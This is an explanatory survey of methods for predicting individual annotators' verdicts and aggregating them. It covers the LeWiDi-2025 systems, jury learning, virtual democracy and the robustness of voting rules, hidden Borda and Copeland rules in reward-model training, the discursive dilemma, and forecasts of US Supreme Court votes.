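For individual yes-or-no verdicts, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* defines an error rate that simplifies to

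error rate for one case = (|t₁ − p₁| + … + |tₐ − pₐ|) ÷ a

where a is the number of contributors to the case, t is a person's actual verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p is the predicted one. If five people judged a reply and the system gets one of them wrong, the error is 0.2. The organisers average this over all the cases. For the inference data, they work out the error for each of the three labels separately and average those.

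Ratings use the same formula, except that each difference is first divided by the range of the scale. On the 1-to-6 sarcasm scale, predicting 2 for someone who answered 4 gives an error of 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

The organisers score soft labels by the distance between the predicted and actual shares of people giving each answer. For the irony and inference data, they use the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. If 60% of people said "ironic" and the system predicted 80%, the shares for "ironic" and "not ironic" are each off by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. For ratings, they use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the misplaced share would have to move. Moving a quarter of the votes by two points gives a distance of 0.5.

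### Putting a person's past verdicts in the prompt

The overall winner on both tasks was Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. It puts information about the contributor into a language model's prompt instead of giving each contributor a separate output layer. The model is a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

The prompt opens with a description of the task and the contributor's demographics, then lists past cases with the contributor's rating of each. For the paraphrase and inference data, the prompt also includes the reason the contributor wrote for each verdict. For example, one contributor gave −1 to a pair of questions about starting work at two different firms and explained, "The companies are different." The new case comes last, with the rating left blank.

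The software then reads the probability that the language model assigns to each possible rating. For a yes-or-no question, it submits the more probable answer. For a scale, it submits the median, because the score penalises distance from the person's actual rating. Suppose the probabilities for one person are 40% for a rating of 1, 15% for a 2 and 45% for a 5. The software submits 2, the least likely of the three, because that answer has the smallest expected error.

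Sorensen and Choi first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets in the same prompt layout, to make it better at learning from examples, and then on the competition's own training data.

The runner-up, DeMeVa, did no such training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted an existing model with ten of a person's past verdicts and asked for that person's next verdict. They compared two ways of choosing the ten. One selected past cases whose text resembled the new case, with a penalty for near-duplicates. The other selected cases whose ratings together matched the person's usual mix. With GPT-4o, selecting by resemblance worked slightly better for irony (an error of 0.294 against 0.300), and matching the mix of ratings worked slightly better for sarcasm (0.172 against 0.175).

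The choice of language model made a much larger difference. On irony, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had errors of at least 0.375, worse than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages in the data. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The prompts did capture some personal habits. One paraphrase contributor used the rating 0 much more often than the others, even for questions unrelated to each other. The predictions tended to reproduce this habit, and they never assigned a 0 to two contributors who rarely used it. But the models also predicted unanimity too often. In one irony example where they missed a disagreement, a post recalls a time when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" The exchange looks straightforward, but more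 than half of the contributors had called the reply ironic.

### How much better than the most common answer

The table shows the errors in predicting individual verdicts. The third system, from the team twinhter, is a BERT model trained on pairs of a text and a contributor. The last row shows the error from predicting the most common answer in the training data for every contributor.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
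|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most common answer | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

On irony, Opt-ICL was the only entry that did significantly better than always predicting the most common answer. Its error rate was 0.289, compared with 0.316 for that baseline, which is about 27 more correct predictions per thousand verdicts. DeMeVa's lead over the baseline was too small to rule out chance.

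Results on the other datasets look more encouraging. With errors converted back to the original scales, Opt-ICL was off by 0.8 points on average when predicting people's sarcasm ratings, compared with 1.2 for the most common answer. On paraphrases, twinhter was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the most common answer. However, the paraphrase and inference data have only four contributors each, and the test sets contain just 50 cases. The data also include hundreds of verdicts from each contributor, and few forums will have that many from each member.

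Sorensen and Choi removed parts of Opt-ICL one at a time to find out which mattered. When the prompt contained one past verdict instead of 16 to 35, the error rose from 0.289 to 0.305 on irony, from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm, from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrases and from 0.270 to 0.321 on inference. It rose most on paraphrases even though those prompts also included the contributor's identifier and the model had trained on that contributor's verdicts, so the identifier was evidently a poor substitute for examples.

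Without training on the competition's own data, the irony error was 0.316, no better than always giving the most common answer. So on the dataset with the most verdicts, past examples helped only a model that had already learned what people in general find ironic.

It is still unclear whether prompting will displace older methods. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in 2026 but left out direct predictions by language models, which had been too expensive and no more accurate in preliminary trials. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on a single high-end processor to complete the irony test set, although Sorensen and Choi hadn't optimised it for speed.

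### From individual predictions to soft labels

The competition's two leaderboards were largely similar, with the same four teams on top in the same order. The three best systems made individual predictions first and then combined them into soft labels. The organisers take this as a sign that understanding individual contributors improves predictions in general.

The soft label depends on how a system combines its predictions for individual people. If it gives each of five people a 70% chance of saying "ironic", counting each person's most probable answer produces a soft label of 100% ironic, while averaging the probabilities produces 70%. Opt-ICL averaged probabilities for the irony and paraphrase datasets. For the other two datasets, it used an equal mix of both methods because that had scored better in development.

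On the irony dataset, Opt-ICL's soft labels had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, so the predicted share of "ironic" verdicts was off by about 21 percentage points, or roughly one vote with around five contributors per reply. PromotionGo, a system that used no information about the contributors, scored 0.428, a statistical tie. For this dataset at least, a team could predict how contributors would split without predicting each one's verdict.

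Results from the older models support the same conclusion. On the Gab posts, the spread of the predicted individual verdicts matched actual disagreement better than standard measures of classifier confidence did. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict disagreement directly from the text, and its predictions correlated with actual disagreement about as well as the spread did.

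In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) train a model on soft labels, the shares of annotators who chose each label, without predicting individual verdicts. In all their tests, its predicted shares came closer to the human ones than those of a majority-trained model or an ensemble. On the Gab data, it also predicted the majority label with a macro F1 of 72.3, against 47.8 for the ensemble, both built on the language model RoBERTa. The ensemble is a weak baseline here because it apparently found no hate speech. Its F1 and its accuracy of 91.5% are what a model gets by labelling every post "not hateful". On abusive messages to chatbots, the majority-trained RoBERTa model scored higher than the soft-label model, by 61.2 to 49.0.

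### Do demographics help?

Demographics made almost no difference to Opt-ICL. Removing them raised the error on the irony dataset from 0.289 to 0.295 and had no significant effect on the other three datasets. The DeMeVa team didn't use demographics because the datasets recorded too few characteristics.

A team from McMaster, however, reported that demographics improved a RoBERTa model, especially nationality and ethnicity. Both findings may hold, because Opt-ICL's prompt still included a person's past verdicts after the demographics were removed, and those verdicts probably contain most of the information that nationality could add about how the person judges irony. Demographics can help more when a model's input has no past verdicts. Even so, McMaster's error on individual irony verdicts was 0.311, not significantly better than predicting the most common answer.

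### When contributors have given few verdicts

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between the number of verdicts a contributor gave and prediction error, although the GoEmotions results fit the explanation that too few verdicts per person lead to poor predictions. They compared contributors within each dataset, controlling for how much each person disagreed with others and how many test verdicts each had. One standard deviation fewer verdicts was associated with an increase of 0.001 in squared error (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003), a small fraction of the effect they found for disagreement.

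This doesn't contradict the Opt-ICL experiment, in which predictions got worse when verdicts were removed for the same people. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people, and those who judge a lot may differ in other ways from those who judge a little. Their regression also gives more weight to people with more test verdicts. Only 5% of verdicts went into the test data, so someone who gave 20 would have about one there and would barely affect the result. Their study is good evidence that moderately active contributors aren't much harder to predict than very active ones, but much weaker evidence about people with a handful of verdicts.

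More verdicts help only if the method can use them. Sorensen and Choi limited their prompts to 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left room for about 16 past verdicts on irony. Contributors had given 120 on average, so the prompts left out most of their verdicts. The software chose the examples at random, and the researchers suggest testing longer prompts and better ways to choose examples.

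### Grouping contributors who agree

One way to handle sparse data is to pool people with similar views. *Beyond Majority Voting* compares every pair of contributors on the texts both judged. For single-answer questions, it measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the contributors into groups, usually three. The majority verdict in each group becomes that group's verdict on a text, and the model learns to predict group verdicts instead of individual ones.

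Tweets in Nigerian Pidgin show why this might help. Eleven people labeled them as positive, negative or neutral, but one person judged 46% of the tweets and another only 4%. After clustering, two of the three groups had verdicts on more than 8,000 training tweets each. The third was still short of data, with only 1,266.

Clustering applied to only 15 of the paper's 40 datasets, because in the other 25 the same few people had judged every text, leaving too few to group. An ensemble of group models predicted the overall majority better than an ensemble of individual models in 11 of the 15, and clustering also improved the multi-task design in 11. The losses could be substantial, as with hate speech in Tigrinya, where the ensemble's macro F1 fell from 71.4 to 64.0.

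Some of the largest gains are over models that had hardly learned anything. On the Pidgin tweets, macro F1 rose from 24.0 for individual models to 51.4 for groups, but a model that always answered "negative" would score about 24, since 55% of those tweets are negative. For the two English datasets, the researchers took at least some of the individual models' results from earlier papers instead of running both approaches side by side.

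Clustering also has a built-in drawback as a way to predict one contributor's verdicts. If two people in Eve's group outvote her on a comment, their verdict becomes the group's, and her dissent is lost before training starts. The tests scored only the overall majority, so they don't measure how often this happened. Someone with very few verdicts is also hard to place in a group, because the agreement scores depend on texts that two people have both judged. In GoEmotions, one contributor judged only three comments.

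### Contributors the model has never met

Forums regularly gain new members, but none of these studies tested predictions for people absent from the training data. In LeWiDi-2025, every contributor in the test data also appeared in the training data, which the organisers list as a limitation. Lowmanstone and colleagues ensured that each contributor had at least one verdict in the training data because their algorithms required it.

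The multi-task design can't make a personal prediction for a newcomer until someone collects verdicts from that person and trains a new output layer. Opt-ICL could in principle make one without retraining, since a newcomer's first few verdicts can go into the prompt, and Sorensen and Choi list this as a potential advantage. A proper test would hold some contributors out of training entirely, then give the model none, five or twenty of their verdicts and score its predictions on the rest. With none, the model would have only demographics to use.

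## Combining predicted individuals into a panel verdict

An annotator model may predict that Ana, Ben and Carla would remove a comment and that Dev and Eve would keep it. The forum then needs a rule to turn these five predictions into one decision. The rule could be a simple majority, or it could give some people more weight or use predicted rankings of several options instead of yes-or-no votes. Two sensible rules can produce different decisions even when every individual prediction is correct.

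### How a predicted jury reaches a verdict

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who runs a classifier decide whose views count and how much. The method has five steps:

1. The operator allocates the seats on a jury, normally 12. A seat can go to a particular contributor in the dataset or to a description, such as "a woman" or "a Black LGBTQ+ woman".
2. For each seat, the software picks a random contributor who fits the description.
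3. The model predicts how each of these jurors would rate the new comment.
4. The software averages the 12 predicted ratings. If the task has yes-or-no answers, it takes a majority vote instead.
5. The software repeats the process with new jurors in the same seats, 100 times in the researchers' tests, and takes the median of the results.

The model uses jurors' earlier ratings to predict how each would rate the comment, so the software can simulate 100 juries in a moment without showing the comment to any juror.

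The median protects the verdict from a few bad predictions. Suppose five juries average 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The median is 1.1. If the last jury had averaged 1.3 instead, the median would be the same, but the mean would fall from 1.40 to 1.06. The median doesn't help if the model makes the same error for every juror, because that shifts every jury's average. The software also reports how the juries split, for example that 85% of them found the comment toxic, so the operator can see how much the verdict depends on which jurors were selected.

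A jury of this kind produces a target weighted by how the seats are allocated. One of the test sets had 9,087 White contributors and 817 Asian contributors. If an operator gives each group three seats, an Asian contributor is about 11 times as likely as a White contributor to sit on a given jury, and so has about 11 times the influence. The weights can also vary from case to case. Gordon and colleagues describe a news forum that reserves four seats for the people an article concerns, such as four women when the topic is women's rights. Two comments with identical predicted ratings from every contributor could get different verdicts because they appeared under different articles.

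Weighted votes have some theoretical support. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) considers a group that must choose a voting rule before it knows what it will vote on or what its members will want. The paper looks for rules under which at least one member agrees with the outcome more than half the time, whatever the probabilities of the members' future preferences. Weighted majority rules that never produce ties meet this condition, and no other rules do. The guarantee offers little to a minority, though, because the member who usually agrees with the outcome could always belong to the majority.

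### Three kinds of information about a rating

The prediction in the third step combines three kinds of embedding. The *content embedding* represents the comment and comes from BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets. The *group embeddings* represent a contributor's self-reported traits, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The *personal embedding* is specific to one contributor.

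Each embedding supplies information the others lack. A new comment has no ratings, so the model has to work from its text, whereas software that recommends films can usually rely on other viewers' ratings of the same film. Most contributors had rated only about 20 comments, so the group embeddings draw on the ratings of everyone who shares a characteristic. The personal embedding captures how someone differs from others in their groups.

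Gordon and colleagues combine the three embeddings with a Deep & Cross Network. Its "cross" layers multiply values from different embeddings, so the model can learn that Eve is strict about jokes on religion and relaxed about swearing. If the model only added the embeddings together, it could learn that Eve is half a point stricter than average, but it would have to apply that half point to every comment. The network also has ordinary neural network layers, which pick up patterns that the multiplication misses. Training adjusts all the parts together for two passes through the data, then keeps the language model fixed for eight more, because models like BERTweet soon start to memorise their training examples.

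The later steps don't require this particular design. An operator using Opt-ICL, for example, could give some contributors more seats by increasing their weights in the average of predicted probabilities.

### The smallest change of seats that flips a verdict

If a jury finds a comment acceptable, an operator may want to know how different the jury would have to be to find it toxic. Gordon and colleagues call the answer a *counterfactual jury*. The software looks for a new allocation with the same number of seats whose average prediction falls on the other side of the threshold, which is 1 on the toxicity scale. Among the allocations that qualify, it picks the one with the lowest value of

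(p₁ − p₁*)² + (p₂ − p₂*)² + … + (pₖ − pₖ*)²

where p₁ is the number of seats the first group has now, p₁* is the number it would have in the new jury, and k is the number of groups.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 for group A, 2.0 for group B and 1.6 for group C. A jury with ten seats for A and two for B averages (10 × 0.6 + 2 × 2.0) ÷ 12, or 0.83, so it finds the comment acceptable. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to 0.95, which isn't enough to flip the verdict. Moving two raises it to 1.07, which is enough, and the squared changes in each group's seats add up to 2² + 2² = 8. Giving one of those two seats to B and the other to C also flips the verdict, with an average of 1.03, but the squares add up to only 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. The software therefore recommends splitting the seats between B and C, although both changes move two seats. Squaring the differences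 favours small changes to several groups over a large change to one.

If changing two jury seats would flip the verdict on a comment, the verdict is fragile, and the forum might send the comment to a human moderator. If ten seats would have to change, the choice of jury hardly matters for that comment.

### Errors on individuals and on ten-person panels

Gordon and colleagues trained and tested the model on the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. The test set had 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments not used in training. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary BERTweet classifier on aggregate ratings. This classifier gives one prediction per comment. The table shows the mean absolute error in predicting individual ratings on the 0-to-4 scale.

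| Contributors | Aggregate model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

A version of the jury model without personal embeddings had an error of 0.81. Group information therefore reduced the error by 0.09, and personal embeddings reduced it by another 0.20. When an operator fills a seat with "a conservative man", the model makes a prediction about one particular conservative man, and most of the gain in accuracy comes from modeling people as individuals in this way.

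The aggregate model's error was 0.25 points higher for Black contributors than for White contributors, and jury learning cut that gap to 0.05. Jury learning was still slightly less accurate for Black contributors than for any other group in the table, but it was more accurate for them than the aggregate model was for any group.

The researchers tested whole panels on 550 sets of ten people who had rated the same comment. They compared the average of the ten predicted ratings with the correct verdict, which was the average of the ten actual ratings. Jury learning had an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for the aggregate model.

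Both models did much better on panels than on individuals, and the difference between them fell from 0.29 to 0.14. Averaging ten ratings removes many of the personal differences that the aggregate model couldn't predict. But an average of only ten people still depends partly on who they are, so jury learning kept an advantage.

Averaging also cancelled some of jury learning's own errors, but not as many as it could have. If the errors for the ten people had been independent and not skewed high or low, the expected panel error would be about 0.19. This estimate is rough because the ten-person panels may have rated easier or harder comments than those in the main test set. Still, the actual panel error of 0.27 is high enough to suggest that the model sometimes made the same mistake about several people at once.

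In this test, each predicted panel consisted of the people who had actually rated the comment. The 0.27 therefore measures how well the model predicts and averages the ratings of a known set of people, but not how well the software performs the second step, picking strangers to represent a description.

### Juries that moderators composed

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to compose a 12-person jury for an imaginary social network. The analysis covers 16 of them, because two had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". In the original data, 74% of raters were White. The proportion of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries as in the original data, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation,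 and ten had prioritized groups that the sample comments attacked.

On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the aggregate model's decisions about whether a comment was toxic, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. Two randomly chosen raters gave different answers 46.4% of the time on comments where the decision was reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

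The 13.6% combines the effect of the moderators' choices with the effect of switching models. The aggregate model had a larger error even on ordinary panels, so some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices by running jury learning twice, once with the seats the moderators chose and once with the original proportions. The test also didn't establish which of the two decisions was right, since nobody had convened the real juries.

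The researchers checked whether the model could predict the kinds of people the moderators had chosen. They sampled contributors who fitted the seats and compared predictions with those people's actual ratings. The error was 0.62 for jury learning and 1.05 for the aggregate model. Jury learning was about as accurate as in the main test, where its error was 0.61. The aggregate model did worse than its earlier 0.90, presumably because the moderators had given more seats to people whose views it predicted badly. All these figures measure error on individual ratings, not on jury verdicts.

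### Virtual democracy

Some decisions involve more than two options, such as which of several hundred charities should receive a food donation. *Virtual democracy* handles these cases by predicting how each voter would rank the options and holding an election with the predicted rankings.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The data contain 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people. The model describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women or dogs would die, and learns a weight for each number from a person's choices. The probability that the person prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

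Φ(β₁(x₁ − z₁) + β₂(x₂ − z₂) + … + β₂₃(x₂₃ − z₂₃))

where the βs are the person's weights and Φ converts the total into a probability using the normal distribution. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 1 gives 84%.

A car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance into one summary model. The car would choose the outcome with the highest score under that model. They compared this shortcut with an election that used a sample of the individual models. The two methods chose the same outcome in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1% with ten.

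Those percentages measure how well the summary reproduces the individual models rather than people's votes, because nobody knows how 1.3 million visitors would have voted on the test cases. Noothigattu and colleagues could compare results with true preferences only by simulating voters and setting their preferences themselves. With 20 voters and five options, voting with the learned models gave the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. Moral Machine visitors made fewer choices, about 14 each.

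### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens to a minority when a system averages people's weights. It considers a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights define a direction, and the angle between the two groups' directions determines how often they disagree. At an angle of 90°, they disagree on half of all pairs of options.

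In this model, the share of disputes that the minority wins equals the angle between the majority's direction and the averaged direction, divided by the angle between the two groups' directions. The table shows this share for a minority that makes up 30% of the population.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
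| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share falls as the groups' preferences move further apart. If people misreport their preferences to get better results, the minority can lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues show that this happens whenever the game between the groups has a stable outcome in which each group reports one fixed set of weights.

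With honest reports, though, the minority does better under averaging than it would if the groups voted on each case separately, because a united 30% would lose every vote. One way to give the minority a proportional share is to pick a random voter for each decision and follow that person's preference, but then an eccentric voter sometimes decides for everyone. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) proposes keeping the individual models separate and applying voting rules over a long series of decisions. In its Moral Machine test, each voter is a country, so a minority within a country has no voter of its own. Respondents were grouped this way because earlier work had found that it made the predictions more accurate.

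### Stakeholders who vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) also tried virtual democracy in practice with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of how they would choose a recipient. For every new donation, the models rank the possible recipients and the software combines the rankings into recommendations for the staff.

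The participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs. On records of past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. That is good for the charity, but it measures the quality of the decisions, not their fidelity to the participants' judgments. A system could improve on the dispatchers and still choose recipients that the participants would have voted against.

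The individual models can be checked more directly. Many participants compared about 100 pairs of recipients, and the models predicted such comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. The groups of participants have different weights in the final ranking, and they set these weights themselves.

### Which voting rules withstand prediction errors

If one in ten predicted comparisons is wrong, an election based on them may have a different result from a real one. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules are least likely to let such errors change the result.

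The food charity uses the *Borda count*. With five options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, and so on down to 0. The option with the most points wins. Many other rules depend on head-to-head contests, where one option beats another if more voters prefer it. Kahng and colleagues consider rules, such as the Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze methods, that follow the results of these contests whenever the results form a consistent ranking.

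The researchers assume that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the voter's true ranking. Each pair that a predicted ranking reverses multiplies its probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1. Two options next to each other in the true ranking are predicted in the right order with probability 1 ÷ (1 + φ), and options further apart are less likely to be reversed.

This can reverse a majority. Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank five options A, B, C, D, E and the other 45 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A beats every other option by 55 votes to 45. Suppose also that φ is 0.25, which means neighbouring options appear in the right order 80% of the time.

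- For the 55 voters, A and B are neighbours, so about 11 of their predicted rankings wrongly put B ahead of A.
- For the 45 voters, B is four places above A, and the predictions reverse that order only about 1% of the time.

On average, B now beats A by more than 55 votes to 45, so a head-to-head rule elects the wrong option. Adding voters with the same two rankings makes this more certain, because the errors consistently favour B. Kahng and colleagues prove that every rule in the family can fail in this way, even when the true margins are large.

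The Borda count is more stable. If one option's average score is far enough above another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. Requiring a larger gap can make ε as small as desired. With ε at 0.5 and 20 voters, the probability is below one in a million. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no two options changed places when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher values some did, mostly those with close true scores.

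In the example, B has 345 Borda points and A has 220, and the prediction errors hardly change that gap. But B also wins with perfect predictions, even though 55 of the 100 voters rank A first. The Borda count withstands the errors partly because it isn't designed to select the majority's first choice. If the standard is what most people would choose, a rule this stable can consistently pick the wrong option. With only two options, such as "keep" and "remove", the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the result is no reason for a forum to change how it counts yes-or-no verdicts.

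The φ implied by 90% accuracy also depends on how far apart the charity's test pairs were in people's rankings. If the pairs were neighbours, φ would be about 0.11, and the models would be very accurate. If they were typically nine places apart, φ would be about 0.71, and the models would order neighbours correctly only 58% of the time. Kahng and colleagues allow for this by requiring a larger gap in scores when the test pairs are further apart.

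The proof also treats errors about different voters as independent, so its guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that the models share.

Borda also did well on a different criterion in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which compares rules for choosing a statement that a divided group can accept. The paper scores each rule by how strong a case groups of voters have, given their size, for vetoing the chosen statement. Borda came second to a rule designed to meet that standard, and plurality, which counts only first choices, came last. This supports using Borda to find compromises, but the comparison doesn't involve errors in predicting people's preferences.

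### Hidden elections in language-model training

Developers of chatbots also combine many people's preferences, usually without holding an explicit vote. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns from those comparisons to score each response, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to a Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give any response any score, the scores rank responses as a Borda count does, by the probability that a random person prefers them to a random alternative. Real reward models only approximate this ranking, because they learn from few comparisons and must generalise to new responses.

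Many developers first replace the individual answers for each pair with the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the implicit rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. If the 100 voters in the earlier example were comparing five chatbot responses, a reward model trained on their individual answers would score B highest, and one trained on majority answers would score A highest. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore change which response the chatbot learns to give.

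Under the Borda count, adding a paraphrase of one response can change which response wins. This matters for generated text because a language model can easily produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla prefer response A to response B, and Dev and Eve prefer B. A wins by three points to two. If we then add a paraphrase of B that all five people like slightly less than B, Ana, Ben and Carla rank the responses A, B, paraphrase, while Dev and Eve rank them B, paraphrase, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

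### When majorities accept the premises but reject the verdict

So far the predicted people have voted on verdicts. A forum could instead ask its members which principles they accept or how those principles apply, then work out the verdicts from the group's answers. The result can differ from that of a direct vote on verdicts, even if every member reasons perfectly.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree that the forum should remove a comment if it targets a particular person and is meant to humiliate, and otherwise keep it. They disagree about whether a certain comment meets the two conditions.

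| | Targets a particular person? | Meant to humiliate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Ben | Yes | No | Keep |
| Carla | No | Yes | Keep |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Keep, 2–1 |

Each person's answers are consistent. But a majority says the comment targets someone, a majority says it is meant to humiliate, and a majority wants to keep it, even though the first two answers require removal under the rule all three accept. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

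If three people answer each of the two questions by tossing a coin, the conflict appears in 6 of the 64 possible sets of answers, or about 9% of the time. In a large group it can be almost certain. If 65% of members say yes to each question, and their answers to the two are independent, only about 42% say yes to both. Most members would then keep a comment that the forum would remove if it followed the majority's answer to each question. Extra conditions make the problem worse. With three independent conditions that 75% of members accept, the share who accept all three is also about 42%. The problem shrinks if the same people tend to say yes to every question, and it disappears if they always do.

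Extending a group's principles can therefore give a different result from extending its verdicts. A method that predicts the majority's answer to each question and then applies the rule would remove the comment, while a method that predicts the majority's verdict would keep it, even if both used perfect predictions about Ana, Ben and Carla. Scored against the majority verdict, only the second method is right about this comment. The scores would be reversed if the forum had instead defined the correct answer as whatever follows from the majority's answers to the questions.

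A method that tries to learn the group's rule from the majority's answers can also get it wrong. Those answers describe a comment that meets both conditions and stays up, a combination that none of the three people accepts. A model trained on many such records might infer that the forum doesn't follow its own rule, or that it follows a more complicated one. If the model were trained on each person's answers instead, its data would show three people applying the same simple rule to different readings of a comment.

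The problem affects chatbots that learn from a written list of principles, an approach called constitutional AI. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is made by aggregating people's preferences about principles, and that someone has to use discretion when the principles conflict. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, the problem arises even without a conflict between principles, since there is only one rule and everyone accepts it. A company could survey the public, adopt only principles and interpretations with majority support, apply them without error, and still give answers that most respondents would reject.

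## Predicting judges' votes and courts' decisions

Courts are a good place to compare individual and majority targets. The US Supreme Court publishes each justice's vote as well as its decision, which is the majority verdict. All nine justices normally vote on every case, so the verdict doesn't depend on who happened to judge the case, whereas with the Gab posts it did.

A justice's vote is the individual target here, and the Court's decision, usually called the outcome, is the majority target. Most cases come to the Court from a lower court, so researchers usually reduce both the vote and the outcome to whether they affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

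Some courts don't allow this comparison. Stiglitz (2026) points out in *The Predictable Court* that the Court of Justice of the European Union and France's chief administrative court publish no dissents. Outsiders can check forecasts of those courts' outcomes, but not of individual judges' votes.

### A statistical model against 83 legal experts

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for the cases argued in the Term that began in October 2002. The same team reported the predictions for individual justices in a companion paper, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues).

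The model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal challenged the constitutionality of a law or practice. The researchers used 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices to build decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. The first question in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. The six facts were identical in two cases about race in university admissions, one involving a law school and the other undergraduates, and the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse in both. She did so only in the undergraduate case.

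The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They predicted cases in their own fields, could read whatever they liked, and didn't discuss their predictions with others assigned to the same case. Both sets of predictions were complete before oral argument.

| | Outcomes | Justices' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 75.0% (51 of 68) | 66.7% (400 of 600) |
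| Legal experts | 59.1% (101 of 171) | 67.9% (1,015 of 1,494) |

The difference on outcomes is statistically significant (p = 0.025), while the difference on votes could be chance (p = 0.571). But the 59.1% is based on counting every expert's prediction separately. If the experts on each case had voted, they would have been right on 40 cases, wrong on 21 and tied on 7, or 66% right excluding ties. The model's lead over the experts' combined vote isn't significant at the usual level, whether ties count as errors (p = 0.067) or earn partial credit (p = 0.262). The project therefore gives good evidence that the model beat a typical expert, but weaker evidence that it beat the experts as a group.

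### Errors that change the outcome

The experts were most accurate about the justices at the ideological extremes and least accurate about those in the middle, especially O'Connor. The model did significantly better than the experts on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist, but the experts did better on the more liberal justices, which is why their overall accuracy in predicting votes was so close to the model's.

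Some of these errors affect the predicted outcome more than others. In a 5–4 decision, one mistake about a justice in the majority reverses the predicted outcome, while a mistake about a dissenter only widens the predicted margin. When the Court splits along ideological lines, the justice in the middle is always in the majority, so a mistake about that justice always takes a vote from the winning side. A mistake about John Paul Stevens, whom the model expected to vote liberal in nearly every case, takes a vote from the winning side only when the liberals win.

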